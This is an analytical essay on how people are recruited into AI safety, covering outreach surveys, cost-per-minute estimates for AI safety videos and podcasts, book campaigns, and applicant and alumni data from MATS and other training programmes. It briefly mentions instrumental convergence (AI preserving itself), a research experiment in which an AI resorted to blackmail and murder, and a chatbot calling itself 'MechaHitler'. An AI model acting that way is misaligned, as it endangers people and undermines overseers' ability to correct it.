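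People who didn't go into AI safety could also say what stopped them. Some will have found the arguments unconvincing, and better outreach might persuade them. Others may have wanted to work in the field but lacked a position, like the two physicists who replied to Wentworth's essay.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers indirect evidence about what brings people into AI safety. It surveyed AI experts, 78% of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as preserving themselves. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Explaining the ideas might make them more concerned, but they may also be unfamiliar with the ideas because they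 weren't worried enough to read about them. Either way, a recruiter would not need to convince most of these experts that there is something to worry about.

*Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* draws on a wider survey that AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped newcomers, ran in early 2021. Someone who helped run it said in a comment on the analysis that they had spread the survey as widely as they could. Judging by when the responses arrived, about half came from the audience of Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. A survey advertised through a student network would presumably have found more people who credited student groups. The same commenter estimated from memory that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents wanted help that already existed but that they didn't know about.

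### Newer routes into the field

The best independent figures come from surveys open to anyone in the effective altruism movement. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that, among people who became involved that year, 17.1% first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, 16.5% from 80,000 Hours and 15.2% from a podcast. More than half of the podcast listeners had heard about it from Sam Harris, so his podcast alone may have introduced about 9% of that year's newcomers. In Open Philanthropy's survey of the same year, only about 2% of respondents mentioned a podcast as their introduction.

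Much of that difference is probably due to timing. Half of Open Philanthropy's respondents had first heard of these ideas by about 2015, before podcasts became an important route. Podcasts may also attract people who are less likely to end up in the kind of career the funder was looking for. The two surveys can't separate these explanations, because nobody followed the podcast listeners of 2020 to see what they did next.

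When the open survey ran again in 2024, researchers classified people's accounts of how they first heard of effective altruism. About 31% of the accounts involved active outreach, such as an advertisement, and 24% involved something the person found independently, such as a book or article. The other 45% involved neither. Personal contacts were particularly important for the most engaged members. This fits the career stories, although more engaged people also have more chances to make such contacts.

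Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey of people who entered AI safety in 2025 or 2026, so we don't know how many first became interested through a video, the news or their own use of an AI system at work. The closest recent evidence is *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next*, a set of interviews with people who had worked for an average of 15 years in areas such as technology, law and policy. Thirteen of them described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. For them, the difficulty came after they had heard of the field.

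Fellowships that receive thousands of applications could easily collect better data. They could ask every applicant where they first heard of AI risk and what made them apply, before making admissions decisions, then follow up with both accepted and rejected applicants a few years later. This would miss people who never applied anywhere, but it would include many who tried and failed to enter the field, and it would record their first contact while they could still remember it. In the 2020 survey, respondents typically took two to four years to go from first hearing of the ideas to coming to the advisers' attention. If that delay still holds, a survey of established staff in 2026 would mostly describe the outreach of 2022 to 2024.

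## Videos, podcasts and books about AI risk

The funder's surveys are too old to say much about the recent boom in AI safety videos. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), took a different approach with Austin Chen of Manifund, a funding platform. He collected viewing figures and costs for about ten channels and worked out what each achieved per dollar. His unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

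adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

The first three terms give the time people spent watching. The other three are judgements. Audience quality is 1 for a random person in the world, and higher for viewers who are richer, more influential or about to choose a career. Fidelity compares a minute of the video with a minute of Robert Miles's videos, Abramovitch's standard. If three minutes of another channel are worth one of Miles's, its fidelity is a third. Unlike Vaughan's fidelity, this also counts how important the message is. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the scorer wants viewers to hear. Someone who wants viewers to change careers, and cares half as much about a pause in AI development, would score a video calling for a pause at 0.5.

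Abramovitch then divided the minutes by the cost, which includes a normal salary for creators who work unpaid, minus any income from advertising and sponsors. Subtracting income distorts the scores of successful channels. He put the costs of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution at $750,000 and its revenue at $500,000, so he divided its minutes by $250,000. If its revenue had been $700,000, the same minutes would have scored five times as high, and a podcast that broke even would have no finite score.

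### One channel, four answers

Abramovitch had no figures from Miles, so he took the views and lengths from YouTube, assumed that people watch a third of each video, and got 31.6 million viewer minutes. He guessed that ten years of work had cost $100,000 a year, or $1 million in total, which gives about 32 minutes per dollar. Miles's videos have a fidelity of 1 by definition, but Abramovitch gave their audience a quality of 12, which raises the score to about 380.

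He concluded that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. He estimated that a dollar spent promoting an existing YouTube video buys about 8 minutes, and that a dollar paid to people on the average global wage would buy 10 minutes of their attention. A dollar spent on a Super Bowl advertisement buys about 8 minutes, or 24 if an American viewer counts three times as much as the average person. Miles's channel therefore produces about four times as many minutes per dollar as the Super Bowl before weighting, and about sixteen times as many after it.

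Miles replied that, according to his own records, his channel had 46.4 million viewer minutes, and he could find only about $300,000 in grants. He also thought Abramovitch should count the AI videos he had made for Computerphile, a larger computing channel, and estimated those at another 97 million minutes.

| Minutes counted | Cost | Minutes per dollar | With a weight of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| His channel, estimated | $1 million | 32 | 380 |
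| His channel, from his records | $1 million | 46 | 560 |
| His channel, from his records | $300,000 | 155 | 1,900 |
| His channel and Computerphile | $300,000 | 480 | 5,700 |

Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include years when Miles funded himself. The last row also counts Computerphile's viewers but not what Computerphile spent to reach them. The second row is probably the fairest, but the fifteenfold spread suggests that the estimates for channels whose owners never wrote back may be unreliable.

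### Trazzi's objections

Michaël Trazzi hosts a podcast, The Inside View, and posts clips about AI safety on TikTok. Abramovitch rated both poorly, and Trazzi objected at length under the Effective Altruism Forum version of the article, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. Trazzi had an obvious stake in the result, but several of his corrections were right.

Abramovitch's estimate of Trazzi's TikTok minutes was too low by a factor of ten. With the correct figure, the result was 160 minutes per dollar before weighting, rather than 18. Abramovitch replied that he had asked for minutes but received only views. Trazzi also noticed that the 17 million views listed for the Future of Life Institute's podcast were for the institute's whole YouTube channel. The podcast had about 1 million, and some 12 million came from three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. Abramovitch said he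 had meant to measure the whole channel and admitted to a wide margin of error. Trazzi still doubted that $500,000 had paid for everything on the channel.

One podcaster thought one third was too high an estimate of how much of a podcast people watch, since his own most popular episodes averaged 12%. Creators of shorter videos had suggested the figure, and it seems about right for their work. But applying it to a two-hour interview could nearly triple the interview's score.

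Trazzi also suspected that some podcasts had bought many of their views. An episode with 20,000 views and 50 likes has far fewer likes than a video with similar views that people found themselves. He argued that the score of such an episode mostly reflects the price of YouTube advertising. Abramovitch answered that the costs already included advertising, and Chen thought perhaps more creators should buy advertisements. Another commenter said they would be shocked if people reached through advertisements were as valuable as those who chose to watch.

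80,000 Hours has the most experience with this kind of outreach. Over two and a half years it spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and sponsored mentions by YouTubers. Its newsletter list doubled, from 279,000 at the end of 2022 to 563,000 at the end of 2024. It cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million in 2025 because the advertisements were not attracting its most promising users cheaply enough. It did not give a cost per promising user, so outsiders can't check the decision. Its judgement still seems credible, because it could have cited the doubled newsletter list as evidence that the campaign had succeeded.

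### How the weights decide the ranking

The corrected score for the TikTok clips depends heavily on the weights. Abramovitch's weights multiply to 0.1, which cuts the score from 160 minutes per dollar to 16, worse than his Super Bowl advertisement. Trazzi's multiply to about 1, which leaves it at 160, within the range for good channels. Most of the gap comes from fidelity, which Abramovitch put at 0.1 and Trazzi at 0.45. Using Trazzi's fidelity weight with Abramovitch's other weights raises the score from 16 to 72. Trazzi first proposed 0.9 for fidelity, but halved it after a commenter doubted that anything on TikTok could deserve so high a weight.

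Miles's 12 is based on an informal survey. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. But Abramovitch had found nearly all the respondents at a San Francisco co-working space and a regular social evening, where people who like Miles are probably common. Trazzi pointed out that Miles was also the first AI safety YouTuber, so he has had the most time to become well known.

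Michael Dickens, another commenter, recalculated the list without any quality weights. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217 views per dollar, ahead of 80,000 Hours' channel AI in Context with 36. Miles came seventh with 7, but he would be second if each of his viewers counted as much as six of anybody else's. When Dickens combined views with minutes, AI in Context came first and the TikTok clips fell to fifth.

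Abramovitch estimates that YouTube charges about three cents for a promoted view, or 33 views per dollar. Six of the ten channels on Dickens's list get fewer views per dollar than that. But advertising looks worse than most creators when measured by minutes watched per dollar, because a promoted view lasts about 15 seconds.

Abramovitch encouraged readers to put in their own weights, and he didn't think his figures should cause large changes in funding. The figures are most useful for spotting very large differences in cost. Rational Animations, for instance, had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the other channels combined, and ranked eighth with or without the weights.

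### Two long videos from 80,000 Hours

AI in Context launched in July 2025 with a 34-minute film about the scenario *AI 2027*. The team expected it to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. A second film followed in October, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". When the team reviewed both films in December, the first had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time, and the second had 2.7 million views and 419,000 hours. Including staff time, the first cost about $160,000 and the second about $174,000.

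The team guessed that an hour of watching video was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. A viewer is less likely than a reader to be the kind of person the organisation is looking for and probably pays less attention, although they are also less likely to have found the ideas in some other way.

| | *AI 2027* film | Grok film |
|---|---|---|
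| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Cost of the equivalent of an hour's reading, if video is worth 1/3 | $0.33 | $1.17 |
| The same, if video is worth 1/300 | $33 | $117 |

The first film was worth somewhere between 4,700 and 467,000 hours of reading. At its 2024 rate, the whole website would take eleven days to get the low figure and about three years to get the high one.

In 2024, 80,000 Hours spent $10.4 million and counted 579,000 hours of engagement with its website, podcast, books and other content, or about $18 per hour. The *AI 2027* film is better value than that average if an hour of watching is worth more than about 1/160 of an hour of reading, and the Grok film is better value if it is worth more than about 1/46. These thresholds slightly favour the films, because the budget also paid for career advice and a job board, and 80,000 Hours didn't count the hours people spent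 using them. The team thought the videos compared well with its other programmes even if an hour of watching is worth only 1/300 of an hour of reading. At that rate, the Grok film cost $117 for the equivalent of an hour of reading, so it can compare well only with programmes that cost much more per hour than the website.

The range is so wide because the team had no good data on who was watching or whether anyone behaved differently afterwards. The team called this its biggest open question and hoped for some clarity within two quarters.

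### From a film to a job

No such results seem to have appeared in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (March 2026) covers the second half of 2025, when both films came out. Visits to the website fell during those months. 80,000 Hours attributes the drop to its marketing cuts, but any traffic from the films was too small to offset them. The films could still have brought in a few hundred excellent newcomers, too few to notice in the total for a site that had 6.6 million visits in 2024.

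The same update reports about 181 newly discovered placements through the job board but gives no figure for video, although the video team had doubled. The job board is much easier to track. 80,000 Hours asked 91 organisations how useful the board had been, and employers can often see where an application came from. Someone who watched a video three years before applying may never mention it.

The organisation's headhunters do targeted recruitment by giving employers lists of named candidates. By mid-2025, they had traced 24 placements to 491 searches. But about half of the people employers eventually hire for these jobs were never in the headhunters' database. They heard about the work some other way, and nobody knows how often it was through a podcast or a video.

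A film would need few recruits to justify its cost. If the *AI 2027* film brought in one extra person for every million views, that would be nine people at about $18,000 each, which is less than most employers pay to hire and train one person. A survey of viewers would almost certainly miss all nine. To illustrate a complaint, one commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* assumed that 1% of viewers would consider changing career, which would now be about 89,000 people. The commenter had followed the film's links to a list of jobs and found that three of the top five were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anyone who thinks that safety staff at these companies mainly help them to ship products would value the film's recruits less.

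Some people have chosen their careers because of popular works. After reading *AI 2027*, a recent UCLA graduate turned down a six-figure consulting job, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and founded the Frame Fellowship with Chen. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, the founder's account, describes an eight-week programme for people who make videos and other content about AI. The programme accepted 11 of more than 150 applicants, and these fellows made over 260 pieces with an estimated 7 million views. The graduate now trains others to do outreach, which helps the field's research only if one of the fellows, or someone they reach, becomes a researcher.

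Emails to political representatives are the best-documented result of media about AI risk. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi argued that funders should count what viewers do instead of how long they watch. His example is a video by the YouTube channel Siliconversations that was entirely about writing to political representatives with a tool built by the campaign group ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40. A film that ControlAI made with Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but, according to people Trazzi spoke to, produced far fewer emails. If it produced fewer than 2,000, its rate was at most one for every 700 views.

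Viewers evidently respond when a video repeatedly asks for one easy thing. But sending the email took 17 seconds, and a career in AI safety takes years, so a video that prompts many emails may be poor at recruiting people. To test the effect on careers, Trazzi suggested checking whether applications for 80,000 Hours' advice rose after Miles published a video recommending it. The government economists who studied teacher recruitment used a similar method, and 80,000 Hours already has the dates and the applications.

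### Podcasts and their advertisers

People spent about 375,000 hours on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in 2024, just over a quarter of the time people later spent watching the *AI 2027* film. But two- or three-hour interviews lose many casual listeners, and those who stay may be closer to deciding whether to work on AI safety. 80,000 Hours suspects that its new YouTube audience is less engaged than its audience elsewhere.

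Drew Spartz, who makes the channel AI Species, suggested judging an audience by what advertisers will pay to reach it. By his account, podcasts can charge more per view than long YouTube videos, which earn 10 to 100 times as much per view as short clips. Advertisers care about sales, so this is only a rough guide to who might become a researcher. Where employers advertise may be a better guide. Abramovitch says that the trading firm Jane Street spends millions to reach potential traders through outlets like the Dwarkesh Podcast and Stand-up Maths, a YouTube channel about mathematics. Jane Street competes for some of the same people that AI safety organizations want to hire. It may also write to mathematicians individually, but it pays to advertise on a channel that anyone can watch and that mostly attracts people who enjoy mathematics.

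AI safety organisations could advertise their vacancies on a mathematics channel. This would waste far less money than television, which was an expensive way for the British government to find teachers of scarce subjects because it showed the advertisements to everybody.

### Books and their readers

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came out in September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller. It argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In a newsletter of the same title, sent out before publication, MIRI called the book its "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public". The book was not meant to recruit researchers, and MIRI has long presented itself as something other than a recruiter. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, when the blogger Scott Alexander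 asked why he should fund MIRI over a group with an "army of bright-eyed Harvard grads", the answer was "moral clarity".

Several organisations offered readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a next step. MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) offered reading groups discussion questions, help finding facilitators and possibly free copies. The Center for AI Safety's *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters* invites readers to join a mailing list. Lens Academy built a six-week introductory course around the book, and its founder, commenting on *Reflections on Lens Academy*, was fairly happy with how it had gone. None of these organisations seems to have published how many readers signed up or how many later applied for a job. If the book works as *Animal Liberation* did, its effect on careers may not be visible until some of its younger readers are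 running organisations.

80,000 Hours has a little more evidence from its career guide, which covers more than AI. In the month after it released the second edition in 2023, newsletter sign-ups were 212% higher than in the month before. Over six months, time spent on the website rose by about 30%. The launch also brought publicity, so the book itself can't explain all of this growth. The organisation gave away about 123,000 books between 2022 and 2024, and it kept doing so when it cut its advertising. It therefore seems to consider people who ask for a free book better prospects than people who click on an advertisement, which is plausible, since reading a book takes many hours.

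### Winning public support

Many of the people now making videos about AI risk want to reach the public rather than recruit researchers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade on persuading elite institutions, which created a supply of people for AI companies, universities and government. Some of the movement's leaders now want to persuade the public. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on digital media, and ControlAI pays popular YouTubers to cover the subject. One of these collaborations got 1.6 million views, while ControlAI's own channel had about 8,000 across all its videos.

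A broad audience suits this purpose better than it suits recruitment. Voters don't need mathematical talent, and legislators give letters from Miles's viewers the same weight as anyone else's. In Abramovitch's formula, this would bring every channel's audience quality much closer to 1, which would remove most of Miles's advantage and help the TikTok clips. Trazzi found that 61% of his TikTok viewers were over 35, and a commenter on *Why I’m posting AI safety related clips on TikTok* expected the clips to do more for public awareness than for the supply of talent.

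The Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles and interviews in newspapers, surveys people before and after they see a piece. It finds that on average 22% come to see AI as a threat to humanity's survival and still do later. It multiplies such rates by circulation to claim that it has persuaded about 1.8 million people. The 22% figure is useful, but the 1.8 million is surely too high, because newspaper subscribers skip articles, while people in a survey read what the researchers give them.

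Views are also a poor measure of persuasion. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports on a month-long camp in July 2026, partly funded by MIRI, where nearly 60 creators had to post a short video every day on any subject. One organiser hoped to get more views per dollar than advertising would. The camp's most popular video was a joke about a woman texting her ex-boyfriend. Spartz told creators at a Frame event that his video about an AI experiment had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. He had found the murder detail in Anthropic's research paper, but such a title may not attract the viewers a recruiter would most want. ControlAI also sponsored a SciShow episode that got 1.8 million views, but the show's creator, Hank Green, still says he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

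So far, the public has worried more about other effects of AI than about extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people ranked the threat to human existence below every other AI worry it asked about, including job losses and damage to relationships. Free Systems' *Memes > Doom* analysed 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos about AI and found that most of the popular ones dealt with practical and personal matters. Campaigners may still win support for regulation, since someone who fears for their job may back the same law as someone who fears extinction. But viewers with these other worries are less likely to apply for a research fellowship.

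Reach can also depend more on timing than on content. According to Fortune (2026), a post by Jacob Coxon about the dangers of AI passed 100 million views within days in September 2026. A nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million views.

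## Selective training programmes and what their records show

Someone who starts to worry about AI after watching a video still has to learn how to do research and convince an employer that they can. Training programmes help with both. They also know much more about their applicants than a video maker knows about viewers, including whom they turned down and what many of their alumni do now. MATS is unusually open about these records. In May 2026 it analysed five cohorts of applicants to improve its selection.

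### From an open call to a mentor

Anyone may apply to MATS, but its staff do not make the final choice of fellows. MATS describes a "chain of trust" in which expert advisers choose the mentors, the mentors choose the fellows, and the fellows often choose their own projects. The mentors are volunteers who work at AI companies, non-profits and government institutes.

For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS (2026) used language models to remove applicants who clearly fell short and to score the rest against written criteria. Those with high enough scores then applied to particular mentors, who set tests, held interviews and ranked the people they wanted. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers:

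| Step | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got as far as a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranking | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 people whom mentors had ranked went on a waiting list.

About three quarters of applicants chose the track for experimental research, among others. MATS scored them with this formula:

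score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Mathematics makes up a fifth of the technical mark, so it counts for only 7% of the total. MATS also multiplies the research mark by 0.6 if the applicant's experience is distant from the mentors' work. If two applicants have otherwise identical marks, the one from the distant field gets a total 20% lower. Wentworth's physicists would therefore start at a disadvantage on this track. The theory track may suit them better. About 5% of its applicants got an offer, compared with 6% on the experimental track.

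Contacts matter too, even though anyone can apply. A reference from an AI safety organisation predicted whether a mentor would want the applicant better than any other kind of reference did.

According to Kidd, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone, and 4.3% in summer 2025. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors, which implies about 90 applicants. Its *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Applications have grown more than twentyfold, while places have roughly quadrupled.

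The rise from 4.3% in 2025 to 5.7% in 2026 doesn't necessarily mean that MATS became easier to get into, because the 4.3% is a share of everyone who entered the first stage, including people who never finished applying. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows, and MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,454 completed applications for that cohort, so about 6.7% of those who finished applying got a place. By that measure the rate fell to 5.7% in 2026, though finishing an application had also become easier.

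*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) includes the diary of one applicant for the winter 2026 cohort, who spent 22 hours applying to MATS and got no offer. The general form took 4 hours, the mentors' own questions 13, a coding test 2 and a work test 3. For the following summer, MATS shortened the general form to one or two hours, and completed applications rose by 50% compared with the summer before. The results of the Ethiopian experiment favour making it easier for busy engineers to apply, but a shorter form also makes it easier for people who are barely interested.

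### What the tests predict

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines a commercial coding test that three cohorts of applicants took. When each admitted applicant was paired with each rejected one, the admitted applicant had the higher score in 70–78% of pairs. Among those admitted, however, scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of their work (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02). MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight.

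That may go too far. Most people admitted had either a good coding score or another strength that made up for a poor one, and both facts weaken the correlation among them. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants with very low scores would have done. The ML4Good organiser had the same difficulty judging from a group of Olympiad medallists whether intelligence mattered.

Other parts of the application did somewhat better. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the recorded features together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. Explaining 26% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, the same as in the earlier example of a noisy test. The true figures are probably lower, because MATS fitted each equation to fewer than 70 fellows and didn't test it on anyone else. MATS thinks an application can identify people who are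 unlikely to succeed, but calls fine ranking among the best fifth "largely guesswork".

### Who gets in and what they do afterwards

In a 2024 survey of alumni from its first four programmes, MATS found that 40% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% had a master's and 20% a PhD. Among applicants, the share at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28% between summer 2024 and winter 2026, and the share with only a bachelor's degree fell from 44% to 35%. MATS's summary instead describes a trend towards fewer credentials, apparently because of its summer 2026 figures, which leave a quarter of applicants unaccounted for.

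By August 2026 MATS had 631 alumni. Of those who finished before 2026, 75% worked in AI safety or security, and 10% of alumni had co-founded a start-up in the field. A few months earlier, MATS had reported that 80% of those who finished before 2025 worked in AI safety or security. The newer figure includes more recent alumni, who had less time to find a job.

Three quarters is a very high conversion rate, but much of it may be due to whom MATS admits. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend, so they were already determined to do this work. When MATS asked its 2023 fellows what they might otherwise have done, half mentioned independent research, 46% studying on their own and 41% a job at a technology company (they could choose more than one answer). Kidd describes the alternative for such people as moving to a research hub and "hoping that a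 mentor responds to their emails". On that view, MATS saves them time and frustration, and keeps some people in the field who would otherwise have given up.

Alumni mostly say that MATS helped. In the 2024 survey, which fewer than half of alumni answered, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The figure combines the two answers, which makes it less useful. When a later MATS survey asked how the programme had helped, 32 of the 123 respondents named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. Some of these benefits may leave other applicants worse off, as when the high-school summer programmes helped students win places at elite colleges.

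MATS could get much better evidence, without disrupting the programme, by comparing its fellows with people on its waiting list. Suppose that 75% of fellows end up working in AI safety, and that 60% of people on the waiting list do so without the programme. About 150 people in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so waiting lists of 63 people each would supply 189 people a year. The comparison would slightly favour the programme because mentors ranked the fellows higher, and MATS would have to exclude anyone on the waiting list who later got in.

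Kidd has argued against the stricter alternative, a lottery among good applicants. He expects human-level AI within years, so he thinks every cohort counts, and he doubts that volunteer mentors would accept people they hadn't chosen. Neither objection applies to looking up what people on old waiting lists are doing now and comparing them with past participants, but no AI safety training programme seems to have published such a comparison.

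### What the cheaper programmes achieve

BlueDot Impact works at the other end of the scale, with short online courses that have reached more than 7,000 people. It has raised $35 million in total. MATS offers each fellow a stipend of $19,200 and $24,000 for computing, besides housing, meals and travel. From these figures one can set rough limits on what each organisation spends per career:

| | MATS, stipend and computing only | BlueDot, if it had spent everything it raised |
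|---|---|---|
| Cost per participant | $43,200 | $5,000 |
| Cost per alumnus now in the field | $58,000 | $35,000 |
| Cost per career, if the programme caused one in ten | $580,000 | $350,000 |
| Cost per career, if the programme caused one in five | $290,000 | $175,000 |

The MATS figures are too low because they leave out staff, housing and the extension of 6 to 12 months that most fellows take, which costs another $46,000 to $92,000 per fellow in stipends. The BlueDot figures are probably too high because it probably hasn't spent all its money. BlueDot almost certainly spends less per alumnus working in the field. But MATS could easily be the better value if it caused one in five of its alumni's careers and BlueDot caused one in twenty. Nobody has measured either share. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's AI safety courses, wrote in 2024 that people take such a course because the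 subject already interests them, so its organisers can never know which later steps it caused.

Someone who takes BlueDot's course and then joins MATS appears in both organisations' totals, which further complicates the comparison. MATS's money also pays for research, so it would be unfair to count the whole cost as recruitment. Its fellows and alumni have produced more than 215 publications, with over 17,000 citations.

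SPAR is a part-time research programme that matches people with mentors remotely and pays no stipend. It took about 300 people in one round in 2025, three times as many as MATS took that summer. That autumn, SPAR accepted 13% of those who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. If every application had an equal and independent chance, about 50% of the last group would have been accepted. The actual rate was probably lower because mentors agree to some extent about whom they don't want, although people who send ten applications may also take less care over each.

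Kidd would bet that the average SPAR participant has much less impact on research than the average MATS fellow. He is probably right, but because SPAR pays no stipends, it can take many people whom MATS would turn down. If a few of them prove excellent, SPAR will have found them at little expense.

AI Safety Camp, in which newcomers work together on research projects, has run since 2018 on between $60,000 and $300,000 a year. Even the larger sum would cover the stipends and computing of only seven MATS fellows. The camp is also one of the few programmes to have paid for an outside assessment, by the consultancy Arb Research, and published it. The assessors warned that the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety, so those who seem to make great progress afterwards may not have needed it. Kidd thinks the camp commissioned the study because it was struggling to raise money,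 and that richer programmes had less reason to. If so, funders could get more such studies by asking for them.

### The dispute over MATS's fellows

In late 2025, Kidd wrote on LessWrong that MATS had raised its standards with every programme for four years. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, replied that something must be going badly wrong with the way MATS evaluates people. He thought it obvious that the median fellow had got worse over the last few cohorts. He said that by the end of a programme, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. He allowed that they might be better machine-learning researchers, but thought they contributed less to the field.

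Kidd pointed to the falling acceptance rate and said that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had consistently risen. Habryka answered that adversarial selection would produce a falling acceptance rate. He also doubted that a field could reach out widely and then protect itself with strict standards. He argued that people who feel the field owes them a place will try to weaken the standards, as has happened at elite universities. Kidd had not felt much pressure of this kind from rejected applicants.

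The acceptance rate can't show whether broad awareness or targeted recruitment works better, because that depends on how many of the extra applicants are suited to the work, as in the earlier worked example.

Mentors' ratings give Kidd less support than he claimed. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives averages out of 10:

| Cohort | Average rating | Fellows rated 8 or more |
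|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 7.52 | 40% |

When Kidd wrote, the most recent of the three available averages was the lowest. The next cohort did better, but MATS changed its rating forms between cohorts and describes the ratings as remarkably stable. The table also leaves out the first two years of the period he discussed.

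The ratings don't support Habryka either. He suspected that any rise would come from a change in mentors, since more of them now want people who can run machine-learning experiments. Mentors' separate scores for fellows' knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims are little help in testing this, because MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that all four of the mentors' scores mostly reflect a single overall impression, which accounts for 60–80% of the variation. A fellow who writes excellent code probably gets a good mark for knowledge of AI safety too.

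One pattern does fit Habryka's worry. In all three cohorts with data, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower marks for commitment, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. Selection could also produce this pattern, because someone admitted with a weak coding score must have impressed MATS in another way, perhaps through obvious commitment.

Kidd and Habryka disagree less about the facts than their first exchange suggests. Kidd accepted that more and more mentors care mainly about carrying out research, and thought this was good for the field because people can learn strategy on the job. MATS had offered workshops and reading groups on strategy several times, but few fellows took much interest. Habryka agreed that people can often learn research judgement at work, but he was much more pessimistic about recruiting people who don't seem to care deeply about the risk. He also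 thought the AI companies, which have the most money and prestigious jobs, were pulling MATS towards the skills they hire for.

Someone who had taken part in both the fourth and eighth programmes held a view between theirs, guessing that quality had gone down slightly, with fewer very impressive people but also fewer very weak ones. A few fellows in the later group seemed never to have thought about the risk, though most were very concerned. The proposed explanation, which didn't involve gaming, was that the first programmes drew on people who had followed AI safety for years, and most of those people have now taken part. If that is right, recruiters can't keep relying on people who already think about the hardest parts of alignment, because there aren't enough of them.

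Richard Ngo, a researcher who has mentored at MATS, thought recruiters should look for technical researchers who want to understand very deeply how intelligence works, rather than for concern about risk. Concern is sometimes a good sign of that curiosity, he said, but recruiters shouldn't confuse the two. Most of the projects he saw at a recent MATS poster session struck him as shallow. He partly blamed incentives, because a finished project helps a fellow find a job even if the mentor would prefer three months of careful thought. His own internship in 2017 had consisted largely of sitting and thinking, and for his latest group he had chosen fellows who seemed happy to do the same. Habryka said he could become quite excited about a programme built around ambitious attempts to understand intelligence. It would probably please Wentworth too, although funders would again have trouble telling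 which fellows were promising and which were idle.

MATS could test Habryka's claim about understanding with an afternoon exercise that asks every fellow to explain, without the internet or an AI model, why a system trained by trial and error might come to seek power. Outsiders would mark the answers without knowing which cohort they came from. Repeating the test each year would show the trend. It is too late to test the fellows of 2022, but ratings from mentors who have taught in many cohorts would help with the earlier years.

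Adversarial selection should also make application scores rise but predict performance less well, as applicants learn to meet the criteria. MATS's figures show no such decline in predictive power so far. The features it recorded explained more of the variation in performance in the two later cohorts than in the first, but the features differed between cohorts and the samples were small. Some applicants do try to game the process, since MATS has caught people cheating on the coding test.

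### Mentors, jobs and the people turned away

In summer 2026 MATS had about 22 applicants for every mentor, but it has plenty of people offering to mentor. For winter 2024–25, it heard from 87 prospective mentors who wanted 223 fellows in total, when it expected to have about 80 places. The share of prospective mentors it accepts has fallen from 100% in summer 2022 to 27% for winter 2026. Kidd thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows, so MATS could grow with more money and desks, but it would have to accept mentors it now turns down.

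In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that many organisations had too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they hired only people who could work almost alone from the start. Because a bad hire uses up scarce supervision, they relied most on having worked with a candidate or knowing someone who had. A fellowship helps because it serves as a long trial period. Some employers wanted four-week trials instead, which would let them assess four or five times as many people, but less research would get done.

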